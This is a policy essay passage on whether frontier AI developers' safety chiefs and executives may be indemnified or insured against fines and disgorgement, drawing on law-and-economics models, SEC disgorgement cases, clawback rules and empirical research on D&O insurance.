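Mullin and Snyder (2009), in *Should Firms be Allowed to Indemnify Their Employees for Sanctions?*, argued that it is usually better to allow reimbursement and fine the company more. In their model, the company may profit from a crime that only its employee can commit, and the government sometimes punishes the innocent by mistake. If reimbursement is banned, companies have to pay honest employees extra to accept that risk, which the companies could bear more cheaply themselves. A larger fine on the company deters the crime without this extra expense.

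Mullin and Snyder also disputed the claim that a ban mainly hurts lawbreakers. A ban makes crime more expensive, as Kraakman and Stone thought. But compared with a simple fine on the company, it adds proportionately more to the costs of honest companies and might force some of them to close. This matters a good deal if regulators often make mistakes, but less if the offence is easy to prove, such as signing a report that says a test took place when the logs show that it didn't.

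They found one situation in which a ban is useful for reasons unrelated to care. Suppose the chief executive told the safety chief to sign the false report, and she has kept the email. A prosecutor could offer to waive her $1 million fine if she hands it over. If her employer will pay the fine anyway, the offer is worth nothing to her. Under a ban, the offer to waive even a small fine could persuade her to hand over the email, and the higher chance of conviction would make the company less willing to break the law. An innocent company has less to fear from such offers, because its employees have no such evidence to trade.

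This argument for fining the company depends on the company having unlimited assets. A frontier developer may be very rich, but it could also cause exceptionally large losses.

### When the harm could exceed the company's assets

Polinsky and Shavell gave the explosion at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as examples of disasters that cost far more than any responsible employee owned. An AI catastrophe could also cost more than the developer owns.

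Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets, and one of its models could cause $100 billion of damage. Spending $30 million on extra safety work would cut the chance of the disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. This would reduce society's expected damage by $100 million, so the work is worth doing. But the company can't lose more than $10 billion, so the work reduces its own expected loss by only $10 million, and it has a financial reason to refuse. A larger fine after the disaster would not change this, because the company couldn't pay it.

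The company's penalty can also be too small even when the company has plenty of money. SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million, while the catastrophes that several AI bills are meant to prevent would cause more than $1 billion in damage. Undetected violations widen the gap. Shavell explained that when only some offenders are caught, the penalty has to equal the harm divided by the chance of being caught, so if regulators discovered one false report in five, the fine would have to be five times the harm. A developer racing its rivals to release a model may also want its safety chief to sign quickly.

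The case for penalising individuals is therefore stronger at frontier developers than at most companies. But a fine imposed only if a disaster happened would do little. Say rerunning the tests would take effort that the safety chief values at $50,000 and would cut the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The effort would be worthwhile for her only if she expected to lose at least $50 million in a disaster, which is more than almost anyone in her position could pay.

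A fine for signing the report without checking it would be more effective, because she has much more control over whether she checks. If the regulator would find out a quarter of the time, and a proper check would remove the risk, an uncovered fine of just over $200,000 would be enough. This is a version of Polinsky and Shavell's argument for punishing employees only if they were negligent. An employee who meets the required standard then avoids the whole penalty, so a limited fine can induce more care than if she had to pay after every accident. The argument is weaker if courts often misjudge what she did. A signed certification reduces that problem by showing who was responsible, though it doesn't always show how carefully she checked.

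The effect of reimbursement also depends on whether the fine comes before or after the company runs out of money. In the earlier version of their paper, Mullin and Snyder found that when a company could not pay a large enough penalty, fining the employee could deter crimes that fining the company could not. But they saw no need for a ban on reimbursement, because a company that had lost all its assets could not reimburse anyone.

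This reasoning is less convincing for frontier developers, which can be rich enough to pay all of their employees' fines and still be unable to pay for a catastrophe. The regulator might fine the safety chief for a false report years before any disaster, when the company could easily afford $1 million, so a ban on reimbursement could make a difference. A ban on insurance could also make a difference, because Side A cover could still pay her fine after the company went bankrupt.

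### Why larger fines are not a substitute for a ban

If someone else pays the whole fine, a larger fine gives the safety chief no more reason to be careful. She would pay nothing even if it were ten million dollars. The payer would lose more and might supervise her more closely, but the legislature could achieve that by raising the company's own fine.

A larger fine can still deter someone with partial cover, but it may have to be very large. If an insurer pays 80% of any fine, the fine would have to exceed about $4.2 million before the safety chief had $833,000 of her own at stake. A policy with a fixed limit is easier to overcome. If it pays no more than $800,000, a fine of $1.7 million leaves her to pay $900,000, which is enough to make her rerun the tests.

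An extremely large fine might even persuade employers to stop reimbursing. In the model that Mullin and Snyder built, a company fully reimburses fines below a certain threshold and pays nothing above it. Suppose the safety chief owns $2 million and faces a 4% chance of a fine. Once the fine exceeds about $2.1 million, it is cheaper for the company to pay her about $83,000 extra in advance and let a fine bankrupt her. If it reimbursed her instead, it would be giving the state money that the state could never have collected from her. (The threshold would be higher if she were especially afraid of losing everything.)

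Even a very large maximum fine, such as the FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day for individuals, might not have the same effect as a ban on reimbursement. Few people would accept a job without full indemnification if another developer offered it. A contract like the one Marc Hermelin had with his former employer could also oblige the company to pay, however large the fine.

### People with few assets

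Even when no one else pays, a fine cannot take more than a person has. If the safety chief owns only $500,000 and the state can't take her future earnings, a $1 million fine can take only $500,000 from her. Rerunning the tests would then reduce her expected losses by $30,000 but cost $50,000, so she skips them. Neither a ban nor a larger fine would solve this. Senior people at frontier developers may be much wealthier, but if most of their wealth is in the company's shares, a disaster could wipe it out before the state collected anything.

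A ban could sometimes make such a person less careful. Suppose the law requires the safety chief to buy full cover, and her insurer can see whether she reruns the tests. Her premium would be $100,000 if she skipped them and $40,000 if she reran them, so being careful would save her $60,000, twice as much as without insurance. Shavell therefore argued that compulsory insurance can be better than a ban when insurers can observe care. But the safety chief would have to pay the premium herself, and under an ordinary D&O policy her employer would pay it.

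If insurers can't observe how careful a person is, the state needs another kind of penalty. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) regarded prison as a possible second-best option when people's assets are too small for fines to work, or when the law sets the maximum fine too low. Prison costs the public money and takes people out of work. Polinsky and Shavell pointed out that both effects could be small if the state imprisons only people who fail to take a required level of care, because nearly everyone would then meet the standard. But this relies on courts rarely making mistakes. Legislators may also be reluctant to threaten prison for failing to check a report, though they might accept a fine.

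### Punishing the right person

Another argument for a ban is that someone who deserves punishment should bear it herself. This argument doesn't depend on deterrence, so it would apply even if her employer supervised her perfectly and reimbursement made no one less careful.

In *Do We Believe in Penal Substitution?*, the philosopher Lewis (1997) compared punishment with debt. If a friend repays your loan, the lender has no complaint, because all that matters is getting the money back. But no court would let a friend serve your prison sentence. A punishment is meant to make the offender suffer a loss, and a friend's suffering does not do that. A serious fine is also a punishment, so it seems that only the offender should be able to pay it.

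Yet, as Lewis observed, most people see little wrong with a friend paying an offender's fine. This would be hard to prevent. If a court required the money to come from the offender's own bank account, the friend could give her the money, and a law against such gifts would have to say how long it lasted and whether it covered gifts made before the offence. But Lewis argued that this difficulty doesn't explain why we accept the practice. If it did, people would often complain that fines are a flawed punishment because others can pay them, and they rarely do. He concluded that we are of two minds about whether one person can take another's punishment.

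This weakens the retributive argument, because supporters who would let a friend pay have to explain why an employer may not. They could answer that the friend is innocent and gains nothing from the offence, while the company may have profited from the false report or encouraged it. A friend also usually helps after the offence, whereas an employer may have promised to pay before the safety chief did anything wrong. These objections apply less to an insurer, which also promises in advance but usually gains nothing from the violation.

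The retributive argument also depends on what the fined person did. It is strong for a safety chief who knowingly lied, but Delaware's good-faith condition should already make it hard for her company to reimburse her. It is much weaker for someone who broke an emergency order after following her lawyers' advice. She may not deserve a $30 million penalty, and if she doesn't, there is no retributive reason to stop her employer from paying it.

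## Why does disgorgement raise a separate problem?

A fine takes money a person had before the violation, while disgorgement takes what she gained from it. Someone who broke a rule by honest mistake may not deserve punishment, but she has no obvious right to keep what the mistake earned her. An insurer that pays her fine removes a reason to avoid the violation, but one that pays her disgorgement order also lets her keep the profit, which leaves her with a reason to commit it.

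### A $5 million release

Suppose a law requires a frontier developer to complete certain tests before it releases a model. An executive releases one before the tests are complete and gains $5 million, from a $1 million bonus for meeting the release date and a $4 million rise in the value of her shares. The table shows what she has left after the regulator catches her, ignoring taxes and legal costs.

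| What the regulator orders | If she pays | If her employer or an insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $4 million ahead | $5 million ahead |
| Disgorgement of $5 million | Back where she started | $5 million ahead |
| Both | $1 million behind | $5 million ahead |

The fine is too small to deter her even if she pays it herself. Disgorgement takes away her whole profit unless someone reimburses her. A ban limited to fines would therefore not apply to most of the money she owes. If the regulator ordered both and the law forbade cover only for the fine, she would still be $4 million ahead, whereas she would break even if the law forbade cover only for disgorgement.

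Disgorgement is a weak deterrent on its own because it can only take back what a person gained. If regulators catch one early release in four, someone who gains $5 million from a release can expect to keep $3.75 million on average. To make the release unprofitable on average, the law would have to add a fine of more than $15 million that she paid herself. If someone else paid the disgorgement, that fine would have to exceed $20 million.

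She is also more likely to be able to afford disgorgement than a fine of that size, since she has already received the money. This is not true if she has spent it or was paid in shares that have since collapsed.

### What American courts mean by disgorgement

Most of the relevant American law comes from cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. Since 2021 the SEC has obtained about $41 billion in financial remedies, of which nearly $25 billion was disgorgement and interest, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Clears Path for SEC's Disgorgement Authority* (2026). An AI safety law could define disgorgement differently, but otherwise a court would probably start with these cases.

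In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a five-year time limit on penalties applied to disgorgement, because disgorgement as the SEC then used it was a penalty. The agency often sent the money to the Treasury instead of to victims, and sometimes took more than the defendant had gained.

In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court let the SEC seek disgorgement as equitable relief, a category of court orders that traditionally excludes punishment. But the SEC could take only the defendant's net profits, and it had to obtain the money for victims. It also generally could not make one defendant pay back another's gains, as the National Law Review explained. Six months later, Congress expressly authorised disgorgement of the "unjust enrichment" a person received as a result of a violation, but did not make clear whether the SEC still had to give the money to victims.

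The most recent ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). Ongkaruck Sripetch had run frauds involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. In some cases, he bought shares, promoted them and sold when the price rose. The SEC asked for more than $4.1 million. Sripetch objected that the SEC had not shown that any investor lost money. The Court unanimously ruled against him in June because disgorgement depends on the wrongdoer's gain, not the victim's loss.

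Justice Gorsuch illustrated this with a 1936 Kentucky case in which a man opened a cave to tourists. About a third of the cave lay under a neighbour's land. The neighbour couldn't reach the cave from his own property and had lost nothing, but he still received a third of the profits.

This reasoning would help a regulator pursue the executive even if the untested model turned out to be harmless, because she could not defend herself by pointing out that nobody lost money. But the neighbour owned part of the cave, and Sripetch had not disputed that he violated his investors' legal rights. The Court did not decide what happens when a violation infringes no particular person's rights. A duty to test a model mainly protects the public at large, so the executive could argue that nobody is entitled to her $5 million.

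A legislature could answer this by directing the money to the state, but then disgorgement would look more like a fine. In a separate opinion in *Sripetch*, Justice Thomas noted that the SEC won disgorgement orders for $6.1 billion in 2024 and returned only $345 million to victims. The SEC replied that it had collected less than $6.1 billion, though it couldn't say how much. Thomas thought this practice was hard to distinguish from a system of fines and would give defendants the right to a jury trial. An AI regulator that kept the money might therefore face slower and more expensive cases.

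### Measuring the gain

The executive's $1 million bonus is easy to measure because she received it for meeting the release date. The $4 million gain on her shares is much harder to measure. Suppose she owns 0.04% of a private AI company. Investors valued the company at $50 billion in a funding round shortly before the release and at $60 billion in another round eight months later, so her stake rose from $20 million to $24 million. The shares have no public market, so nobody can check how their price moved on the day of the release.

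During those eight months, the company also signed a large contract for chips, a rival's model disappointed its users, and investors became more enthusiastic about AI in general. An expert might attribute half of the increase to the new model, which would put her gain from the shares at $2 million.

Even that may be too much, because releasing the model was not itself illegal. She could have finished the tests and released the same model two months later. The violation gained her the value of those two months, which might be only a tenth of the increase, or $400,000. Including the bonus, a court could plausibly order her to give up $1.4 million, $3 million or the full $5 million.

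Her lawyers would have good reason to press for the lowest figure. In *Sripetch*, the SEC conceded that it can take only net profits causally connected to the violation. Bloomberg Tax's *What the SEC Gave Up to Win Its Supreme Court Disgorgement Case* (2026) therefore advised defence lawyers to contest the causal link and the calculation. In the Kentucky case, the court could divide the profits by how much of the cave lay under each property, but there is no obvious way to divide a company's valuation.

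Estimates of improper gains can vary widely, even for investments with daily prices. When the investment bank Bear Stearns had to work out how much its clients had made from improper trading in mutual funds, its lawyers used three methods and got $519 million, $306 million and $140 million. The figures come from Judge Rivera's dissent in *J.P. Morgan Sec. Inc. v Vigilant Ins. Co* (2021), a New York case in which DiFiore wrote the majority opinion.

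These errors matter more if a ban stops anyone else from paying. If the early release brought the executive $1.4 million but a court ordered her to disgorge $5 million, the extra $3.6 million would in effect be a fine that she had to pay from her own savings. If she gained $5 million and the court ordered only $1.4 million, she would keep most of her profit despite the ban. A ban on cover for disgorgement is therefore fairer if the company can still pay for lawyers and experts to contest the amount.

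She may also still hold the shares, and an order to pay $4 million in cash would be harsh if their price later fell. Taking back shares would avoid this problem, but a court would still have to decide how many she gained from the violation.

### Returning one's own gains is not a loss

American courts often refuse to make insurers pay for disgorgement, even without a special ban. In the leading case, shareholders who had sold their company to Level 3 Communications accused it of tricking them into selling. Level 3 settled for $11.8 million after the trial started and claimed on its D&O policy. A district court ordered the insurer to pay $10 million, which excluded the share of one seller who had been a director of a Level 3 subsidiary.

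The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit reversed that decision. Posner (2001) wrote in *Level 3 Communications, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* that a policy covering "loss" does not cover the return of an ill-gotten gain. A thief who has to return stolen property is no worse off than before the theft.

Level 3 pointed out that the sellers hadn't asked for their shares back. They wanted the difference between what the shares were worth at the time of the trial and what Level 3 had paid, which is a normal way to calculate damages for fraud. Posner replied that this was still an attempt to take Level 3's net benefit from the fraud, whatever the sellers called it. The settlement didn't matter either, because if settlements were always covered, Level 3 could have agreed to pay the sellers everything they demanded, almost $70 million, then had its insurer cover the payment and kept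 the profit.

By the same logic, the executive's D&O policy probably would not reimburse her for the $5 million, though it might still pay for her defence. Posner gave the example of a company that spends heavily on lawyers because it doesn't know that one of its officers stole property for the company's benefit. Those legal costs are a real loss, because no gain offsets them.

In *Level 3*, Posner was interpreting a contract, so he did not have to decide whether the law would forbid a policy that expressly covered ill-gotten gains. But in a 2012 case brought by the metals company Ryerson, he wrote that no state would enforce such a policy, Courthouse News reported. Ryerson wanted its insurer to cover a $29 million settlement of a fraud claim. The outcome might have been different if the settlement had divided the money between restitution and damages.

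This protection against insured disgorgement has gaps. Carlton Fields' *From Level 3 to Genzyme* reports that few policies expressly exclude disgorgement and that some courts have rejected Posner's reasoning. Insurers can also struggle to prove what a settlement was for. Carlton Fields' *7th Cir. Holds Insurance Coverage Applies to Settlement Payments for Alleged Anti-Kickback* describes a later case in which the Seventh Circuit itself made an insurer pay because the insurer could not show that the settlement returned an unlawful gain. There was little evidence because the parties had settled without litigation. The executive could try to get coverage the same way, by settling early and describing the payment as compensation for people the model had harmed.

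### When the gains belonged to someone else

Posner's argument doesn't work if the person paying never received the money. This was the issue in the New York case about Bear Stearns. The SEC had accused the bank of helping hedge funds trade mutual fund shares after the market closed, at prices set before it closed, and of helping them hide other trading that the mutual funds didn't want. In 2006 Bear Stearns agreed to pay a $90 million penalty and $160 million that the settlement called disgorgement.

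About $20 million of that disgorgement was the bank's own revenue from the trades. The bank asked its insurers to cover only the other $140 million, which it said represented its clients' profits. The insurers refused, partly because their policies excluded "fines or penalties imposed by law".

New York's highest court sided with the bank on this point. DiFiore reasoned that a penalty punishes and is not measured by anyone's loss. The $140 million came from an estimate of the clients' gains and the matching losses of other investors, and it was at least partly meant to compensate those investors. An insurer also has to prove that an exclusion clearly applies. The insurers relied on *Kokesh*, but that case interpreted a time limit, and the Supreme Court decided it long after Bear Stearns bought the policies in 2000. The court did not order the insurers to pay, because a lower court still had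 to consider their other defences.

The result is compatible with *Level 3*. The New York court had explained in 2013, in an earlier ruling in the same dispute, that coverage for disgorgement is refused to stop a wrongdoer from keeping its gains at an insurer's expense. Pillsbury's *JP Morgan Decision Curtails the Phantom Restitution Defense* quotes the court's conclusion that this reason did not apply to the clients' profits. Reimbursing the $140 million would spare Bear Stearns a cost without letting it keep a profit.

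Rivera thought that having to give up someone else's profit made the payment more of a penalty. Giving up your own profit returns you to where you started, but giving up someone else's leaves you worse off, so it is a stronger deterrent. Insurance cover would remove much of that deterrent. This is a good argument for a ban that covers both types of payment, although it is the ordinary moral-hazard argument about fines.

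Suppose the early release earned the developer $20 million, and a regulator ordered the executive to pay that as well as her own $5 million. The $20 million would work like a fine on her, because she never received it. *Liu* makes such an order unlikely under federal securities law, but an AI safety law could allow it. If a legislature banned cover only for "disgorgement of the person's own gains," she could still insure the $20 million. To prevent that, the legislature would have to include such payments in its ban on covering fines.

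These rulings also concern only insurance. If the executive met Delaware's good-faith condition, her employer could still pay the $5 million from its own funds, and she would keep the money at its shareholders' expense.

### The SEC's rule on recovering pay

One federal rule stops employers from doing this, though not for safety violations. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) introduced Rule 10D-1, which applies to companies listed on American stock exchanges. If a listed company has to correct its accounts, it must recover the incentive pay its executives received because of the wrong figures. The rule is the closest existing model for a cover ban that reaches disgorgement, although the money goes to the company, not the state.

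Suppose an executive received a $1 million bonus because her company reported $10 billion in revenue. The correct figure was $9.5 billion, for which she would have received $600,000. The company must recover the other $400,000. According to the SEC's shorter guide to the rule, the company looks back over the three financial years before it had to correct its accounts, and calculates the amount before tax. She therefore owes the full $400,000 even if she paid much of it in tax.

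She owes it even if the error was not her fault. Many companies and law firms wanted boards to have more freedom to let executives keep the money, for instance when the executives weren't to blame or the amount was small. The SEC refused, partly because boards might have short-term reasons not to pursue their own executives. A company can give up on recovering the money only in narrow circumstances, such as when the direct cost of recovery would exceed the amount owed.

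The rule then prohibits the company from indemnifying current or former executives against the loss of this pay. The SEC reasoned, in a passage quoted by Liz Dunshee on *The Advisors' Blog*, that a company has not really recovered the money if it has agreed to soften the consequences. According to the same post, the rule automatically overrides existing indemnification agreements that conflict with it. An executive with a contract like Marc Hermelin's could not use it to get her bonus back.

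Under the SEC's clawback rules, executives may buy their own insurance, but the company may not pay or reimburse the premiums, as The D&O Diary's *Insurance Implications of the SEC's New Compensation Clawback Rules* (2022) explained. This is weaker than banning the insurance itself, because an insured executive has less reason to care whether she has to return her bonus, even if she paid the premium herself.

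The premium restriction may be open to challenge because it appears in the SEC's explanation of the rule, not in the rule itself. The rule prohibits only indemnification and never mentions insurance, as the National Law Review's *Has The SEC Conflated Indemnification And Insurance?* (2022) pointed out. Legislators could avoid this dispute by putting the restriction in the text of an AI safety law.

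Rule 10D-1 would need other changes to work for AI safety. It doesn't cover private developers, and it applies only when a company's accounts contain errors, which releasing an untested model doesn't cause. A legislature could instead require a developer to take back any bonus or shares its executives received for releasing a model whenever a regulator or court found that the release broke a testing rule.

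Taking back the shares themselves would avoid much of the measurement problem. Under Rule 10D-1, an executive who still holds shares she should not have received can return them, so nobody has to work out their value. Similarly, a private AI company that gave the executive 10,000 shares for releasing the model on time could take back 10,000 shares without working out why their price had changed.

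But this method would recover only the executive's $1 million bonus, because the other $4 million came from shares she already owned. To recover the rest, a court would have to decide how much of the shares' increase in value the violation had caused. Alternatively, the legislature could set a larger fine and forbid anyone else to pay it. That would be simpler, but the fine would be less closely tied to her gain.

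## Does insurance make executives more reckless, or do insurers make them more careful?

Executives with generous D&O insurance tend to make worse decisions for their shareholders. The insurance may not be the cause, because executives who expect trouble may buy more of it. Insurers also have a reason to prevent the mistakes they pay for, which could make executives more careful, but D&O insurers seem to do little to supervise the people they cover.

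### Insured executives and company takeovers

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Canada, where listed companies have to disclose their D&O policies. *Directors' and officers' liability insurance and acquisition outcomes* (Lin, Officer and Zou, 2011) examined 709 takeovers by 278 Canadian companies between 2002 and 2008. Takeovers are a good test because executives can benefit from running a larger company even when shareholders lose money, and shareholders often sue over bad deals. About 72% of the buyers had D&O insurance.

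The researchers measured how far each buyer's share price moved in the five days around the announcement, beyond what would be expected from the wider market's movement. On this measure, shares rose by an average of 1.42% for buyers without D&O insurance and 0.32% for buyers with it. For a company worth C$1 billion, the difference is C$11 million. Insured buyers also seemed to overpay. In the roughly 160 deals where the researchers could measure the price, insured buyers paid on average 47.6% more than the target's share price four weeks earlier, compared with 22.9% for uninsured buyers.

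The difference in returns remained after the researchers controlled for the buyer's size, the payment method, the type of target and other factors. Returns 1.25 to 1.45 percentage points lower were associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in cover relative to the company's value. Buyers with above-median cover also became less profitable after their takeovers, while those with less cover did not.

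Moral hazard would explain all of this, but a lower average return does not prove that insured directors made worse decisions. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that uninsured directors might reject every deal except obvious bargains, because a failure could cost them personally. Their deals would then return more on average, even though their shareholders missed other, modestly profitable deals. Similarly, a safety chief who pays her own fines might refuse to sign some sound reports as well as doubtful ones.

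### Do riskier executives buy more cover?

Another possible explanation is adverse selection, in which people who are more likely to make a claim buy more insurance. If insurance makes executives careless, banning it should make them more careful. But if careless executives buy more insurance, a ban might not change their behaviour.

Adverse selection is probably the better explanation for the findings of an early American study. *Managerial Opportunism* (Chalmers, Dann and Harford, 2002) used confidential insurance data on 72 companies that went public between 1992 and 1996. Shares in the companies that bought more D&O cover when they went public performed significantly worse over the next three years. The researchers suggested that managers knew when their shares were overpriced and bought extra cover because they expected lawsuits once the price fell. If so, the overpricing came before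 the insurance and wasn't caused by it. The sample is also small.

Gupta and Prakash also found signs that D&O purchases reflect what managers privately know. When insiders had more control of a company than their shareholdings would suggest, lower cover limits were associated with better performance, even after accounting for governance quality and the risk of being sued. Perhaps insiders who expected few problems saw little reason to pay for more cover.

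But many companies may not choose their insurance that carefully. *Is the Demand for Corporate Insurance a Habit*, which used Canadian data, found that the best predictor of a company's D&O policy was its policy the year before. The company's finances and governance had no apparent effect, and there was no evidence of opportunism. If companies mostly renew out of habit, few of the Canadian acquirers would have bought insurance because they were planning a reckless takeover. That would make moral hazard a more plausible explanation for their bad deals.

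Lin and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by using the typical level of cover in each company's industry to predict the company's own cover, since one executive's plans hardly affect an industry average. Companies with more predicted cover still made worse takeovers. The result also held in a smaller sample of 238 deals that excluded companies with more than two deals.

This method works only if an industry's typical cover has no other connection with the quality of its takeovers. During a takeover boom, companies in an industry might buy more cover because they expect more lawsuits, and also overpay because several bidders want the same targets. Moral hazard is therefore a likely explanation for the study's results, but not a proven one.

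### What happened when Nevada protected executives

Changes in the law can be a better test, because they affect careful and careless executives at the same time. In 2001 Nevada greatly reduced the personal liability of directors and officers at companies incorporated there. *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* (Donelson and Yust, 2014) compared how Nevada companies and others changed after the law. Nevada companies lost value relative to the others, especially where investors already had little protection. Their operating performance worsened, and they had to correct more errors in their accounts.

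In *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, Eldar (2017) disputed the loss of value. About two thirds of the Nevada companies in Eldar's sample had already exempted their leaders from much of this liability in their charters, so the law should have changed little for them. Donelson and Yust had also used only 132 companies and left out those that moved into or out of Nevada. When Eldar repeated the analysis with 204 companies, including some that had moved, the effect on value was still negative but small and not statistically significant. In a separate test of 106 companies, Eldar found no evidence that share prices fell when the law passed.

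Eldar concluded that Nevada's law may even help the small companies that choose it, perhaps by saving them the cost of lawsuits and hostile takeovers. But these companies are much smaller than frontier developers. The median Nevada company in Eldar's data had about $17 million in assets.

A second Nevada law provides more evidence about large companies. Nevada's courts had kept borrowing from Delaware's stricter rules, so in 2017 the legislature told them to stop. The law also confirmed that directors need not put shareholders first and made directors harder to sue. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2026), in *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy*, compared 151 Nevada companies with 3,041 others over the two years before and after the law. The market value of the Nevada companies, relative to the book value of their assets, fell by about 4.2% compared with the others. The drop was roughly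 twice as large for bigger companies as for smaller ones.

Nevada companies also made more takeovers after 2017, and investors reacted worse to them, much as they did to takeovers by the insured buyers in Canada. Directors missed more meetings and boards became less independent. Chief executives' pay rose relative to that of their peers.

Because all of these companies are incorporated in one state, some other change affecting Nevada could have caused the loss. Bennett and colleagues checked the most obvious possibilities by leaving out gambling companies, and then companies that the 2017 federal tax cuts might have affected differently. The result held each time. A more serious limitation is that the law weakened directors' duty to shareholders as well as protecting them from lawsuits. Some of the loss may have come from the weaker duty, which has nothing to do with insurance.

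Making directors easier to sue doesn't always help shareholders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (2019) describes a study of a Delaware Supreme Court ruling that was meant to protect shareholders. The ruling increased directors' risk of being sued and reduced the value of Delaware companies. The findings suggest that both too little and too much liability do damage. The companies may instead have lost value because investors dislike any sudden change in the rules.

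### Shareholder lawsuits are not fines

These studies mostly concern shareholder lawsuits, not fines from regulators. They also measure executives' conduct mainly by the value of their companies, which could miss carelessness that harms only the public. For example, skipping a safety test might increase a developer's value if it lets the company release a model a month earlier.

Some research on tax comes closer, because tax avoidance mainly hurts the government. *How Director and Officer Liability Affects Corporate Tax Avoidance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that companies incorporated in Nevada paid cash tax rates 15% lower than companies incorporated elsewhere. But Nevada's law does not protect anyone from federal tax penalties, so the connection with personal liability is indirect. Companies that dislike scrutiny may also be more likely to choose Nevada.

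The tax researchers tried to deal with this by using companies' locations, because a company based in a state next to Nevada is more likely to incorporate there, whatever its attitude to tax. Eldar was sceptical of this kind of method in research on company value, because a company's location can affect its value in other ways. Location could also affect a company's taxes in other ways.

Research on accounting is probably more relevant to a safety chief, because it concerns how readily companies disclose bad news. Between 1986 and 2002, all 50 states passed laws that reduced the risk of lawsuits against non-executive directors. Basu and Liang (2019), in *Director–Liability–Reduction Laws and Conditional Conservatism*, found that company accounts then became less conservative, meaning slower to recognise losses relative to gains. The states acted at different times, so a single national event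 would not easily explain the change.

Even this study concerns laws that removed liability, not insurance that covered it. A direct test would compare how people behave before and after a ban on insuring their fines, and New Zealand's consumer lending law might make that comparison possible. Until that is done, it is reasonable to think that insuring a safety chief's fine would make her somewhat less careful, but nobody can say by how much.

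### How insurers can prevent harm

Ben-Shahar and Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can act as private regulators. They can charge dangerous customers more, inspect them, and refuse to cover the worst. An insurer also sees claims from many customers, so it may learn sooner than any one of them which precautions work.

Fire insurance is a common example of insurers making policyholders more careful. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model safety codes now form the basis of many state and local laws, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Insurers still assess how strictly each community enforces its codes and set prices accordingly.

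*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives examples of insurers making cars and factories safer. Car insurers paid for crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags. In the 1910s, American law made employers responsible for injuries at work, and insurers responded by sending inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better machines were also partly responsible. Trout works for a start-up that insures AI risks, but the research predates that job.

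Trout accepts that moral hazard is a danger, but argues that insurers can more than offset it when their customers already take too little care. For example, a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but they don't pay for that protection. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from every house it saves, so it has more reason to pay for fire prevention than any single homeowner. Similarly, when an AI developer pays for safety research, its rivals benefit from the results. An insurer covering several developers could gain by funding research for all of them.

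This argument works for insurance against harm but is much weaker for insurance against an individual's fine. An insurer that has to pay when a model causes a blackout has a reason to prevent blackouts. If it covers only the safety chief's $1 million fine, it loses nothing from the blackout itself. It has a reason to prevent the fine, and better testing would help with that, but so would a good lawyer or a vaguely worded report.

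### Why D&O insurers rarely supervise executives

*The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (Baker and Griffith, 2007) drew on interviews with people who worked in or with the D&O insurance industry. It found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor a company's leadership after selling it a policy. This is the best direct evidence on the question, though it is nearly twenty years old and predates AI safety law.

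D&O insurers assess companies before covering them. According to earlier research that Lin and colleagues reviewed, premiums vary with the quality of a company's governance and disclosure. But the company, not the careless executive, usually pays the higher premium.

Insurers also seem to make little use of deductibles and refused claims, which Shavell described as substitutes for watching the insured. In the Canadian sample, most policies had no deductible for individuals. Canadian insurers seldom contested D&O claims unless the directors admitted dishonesty, according to a 2006 study cited by Lin and colleagues. Insurers like these would probably have covered a safety chief who honestly forgot to check her report, without charging her a deductible.

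This is less surprising given that executives often help select the insurance that protects them, and few would prefer an insurer that interviews their staff and reads their test logs. Inspections also cost insurers money, which a competitor could save by inspecting less.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Abraham and Schwarcz argued that scholars had exaggerated how well insurers regulate behaviour in general. Insurers have only a limited reason to prevent losses. If one insurer pays to find out which safety tests work best, its rivals can copy the results for nothing. An insurer can also stay profitable without making anyone safer, as long as it charges enough to cover its customers' claims.

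### What cyber insurance suggests about AI

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from incidents such as data breaches and ransomware attacks, is the closest precedent for AI. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them.

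According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), this mostly did not happen. Most insurers still set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. They assessed customers mainly through long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

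Insurers also lacked good data, because companies hid many attacks and criminals kept changing their methods. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) explains that a wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with AI. Developers have little reason to publicise their failures, models change quickly, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Few insurers employ people who could judge a frontier model's safety tests. An insurer that can't tell good testing from bad can't offer lower premiums to developers that test their models well.

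Insurers may even make it harder to learn from accidents. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because victims might have used those findings in court. Trout, who is otherwise much more hopeful about insurance, calls this a "dark pattern". The practice reduced what insurers might have to pay without making another attack less likely.

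Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require a few measures, including multi-factor authentication. AI insurers could similarly attack a model themselves to find its weaknesses, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor until it fails.

Trout thinks even crude premiums could help, because an insurer would charge a developer more as it released models more widely. That might discourage reckless expansion, but it would not reward a developer for testing a model properly before release, which is what a safety chief's report is about.

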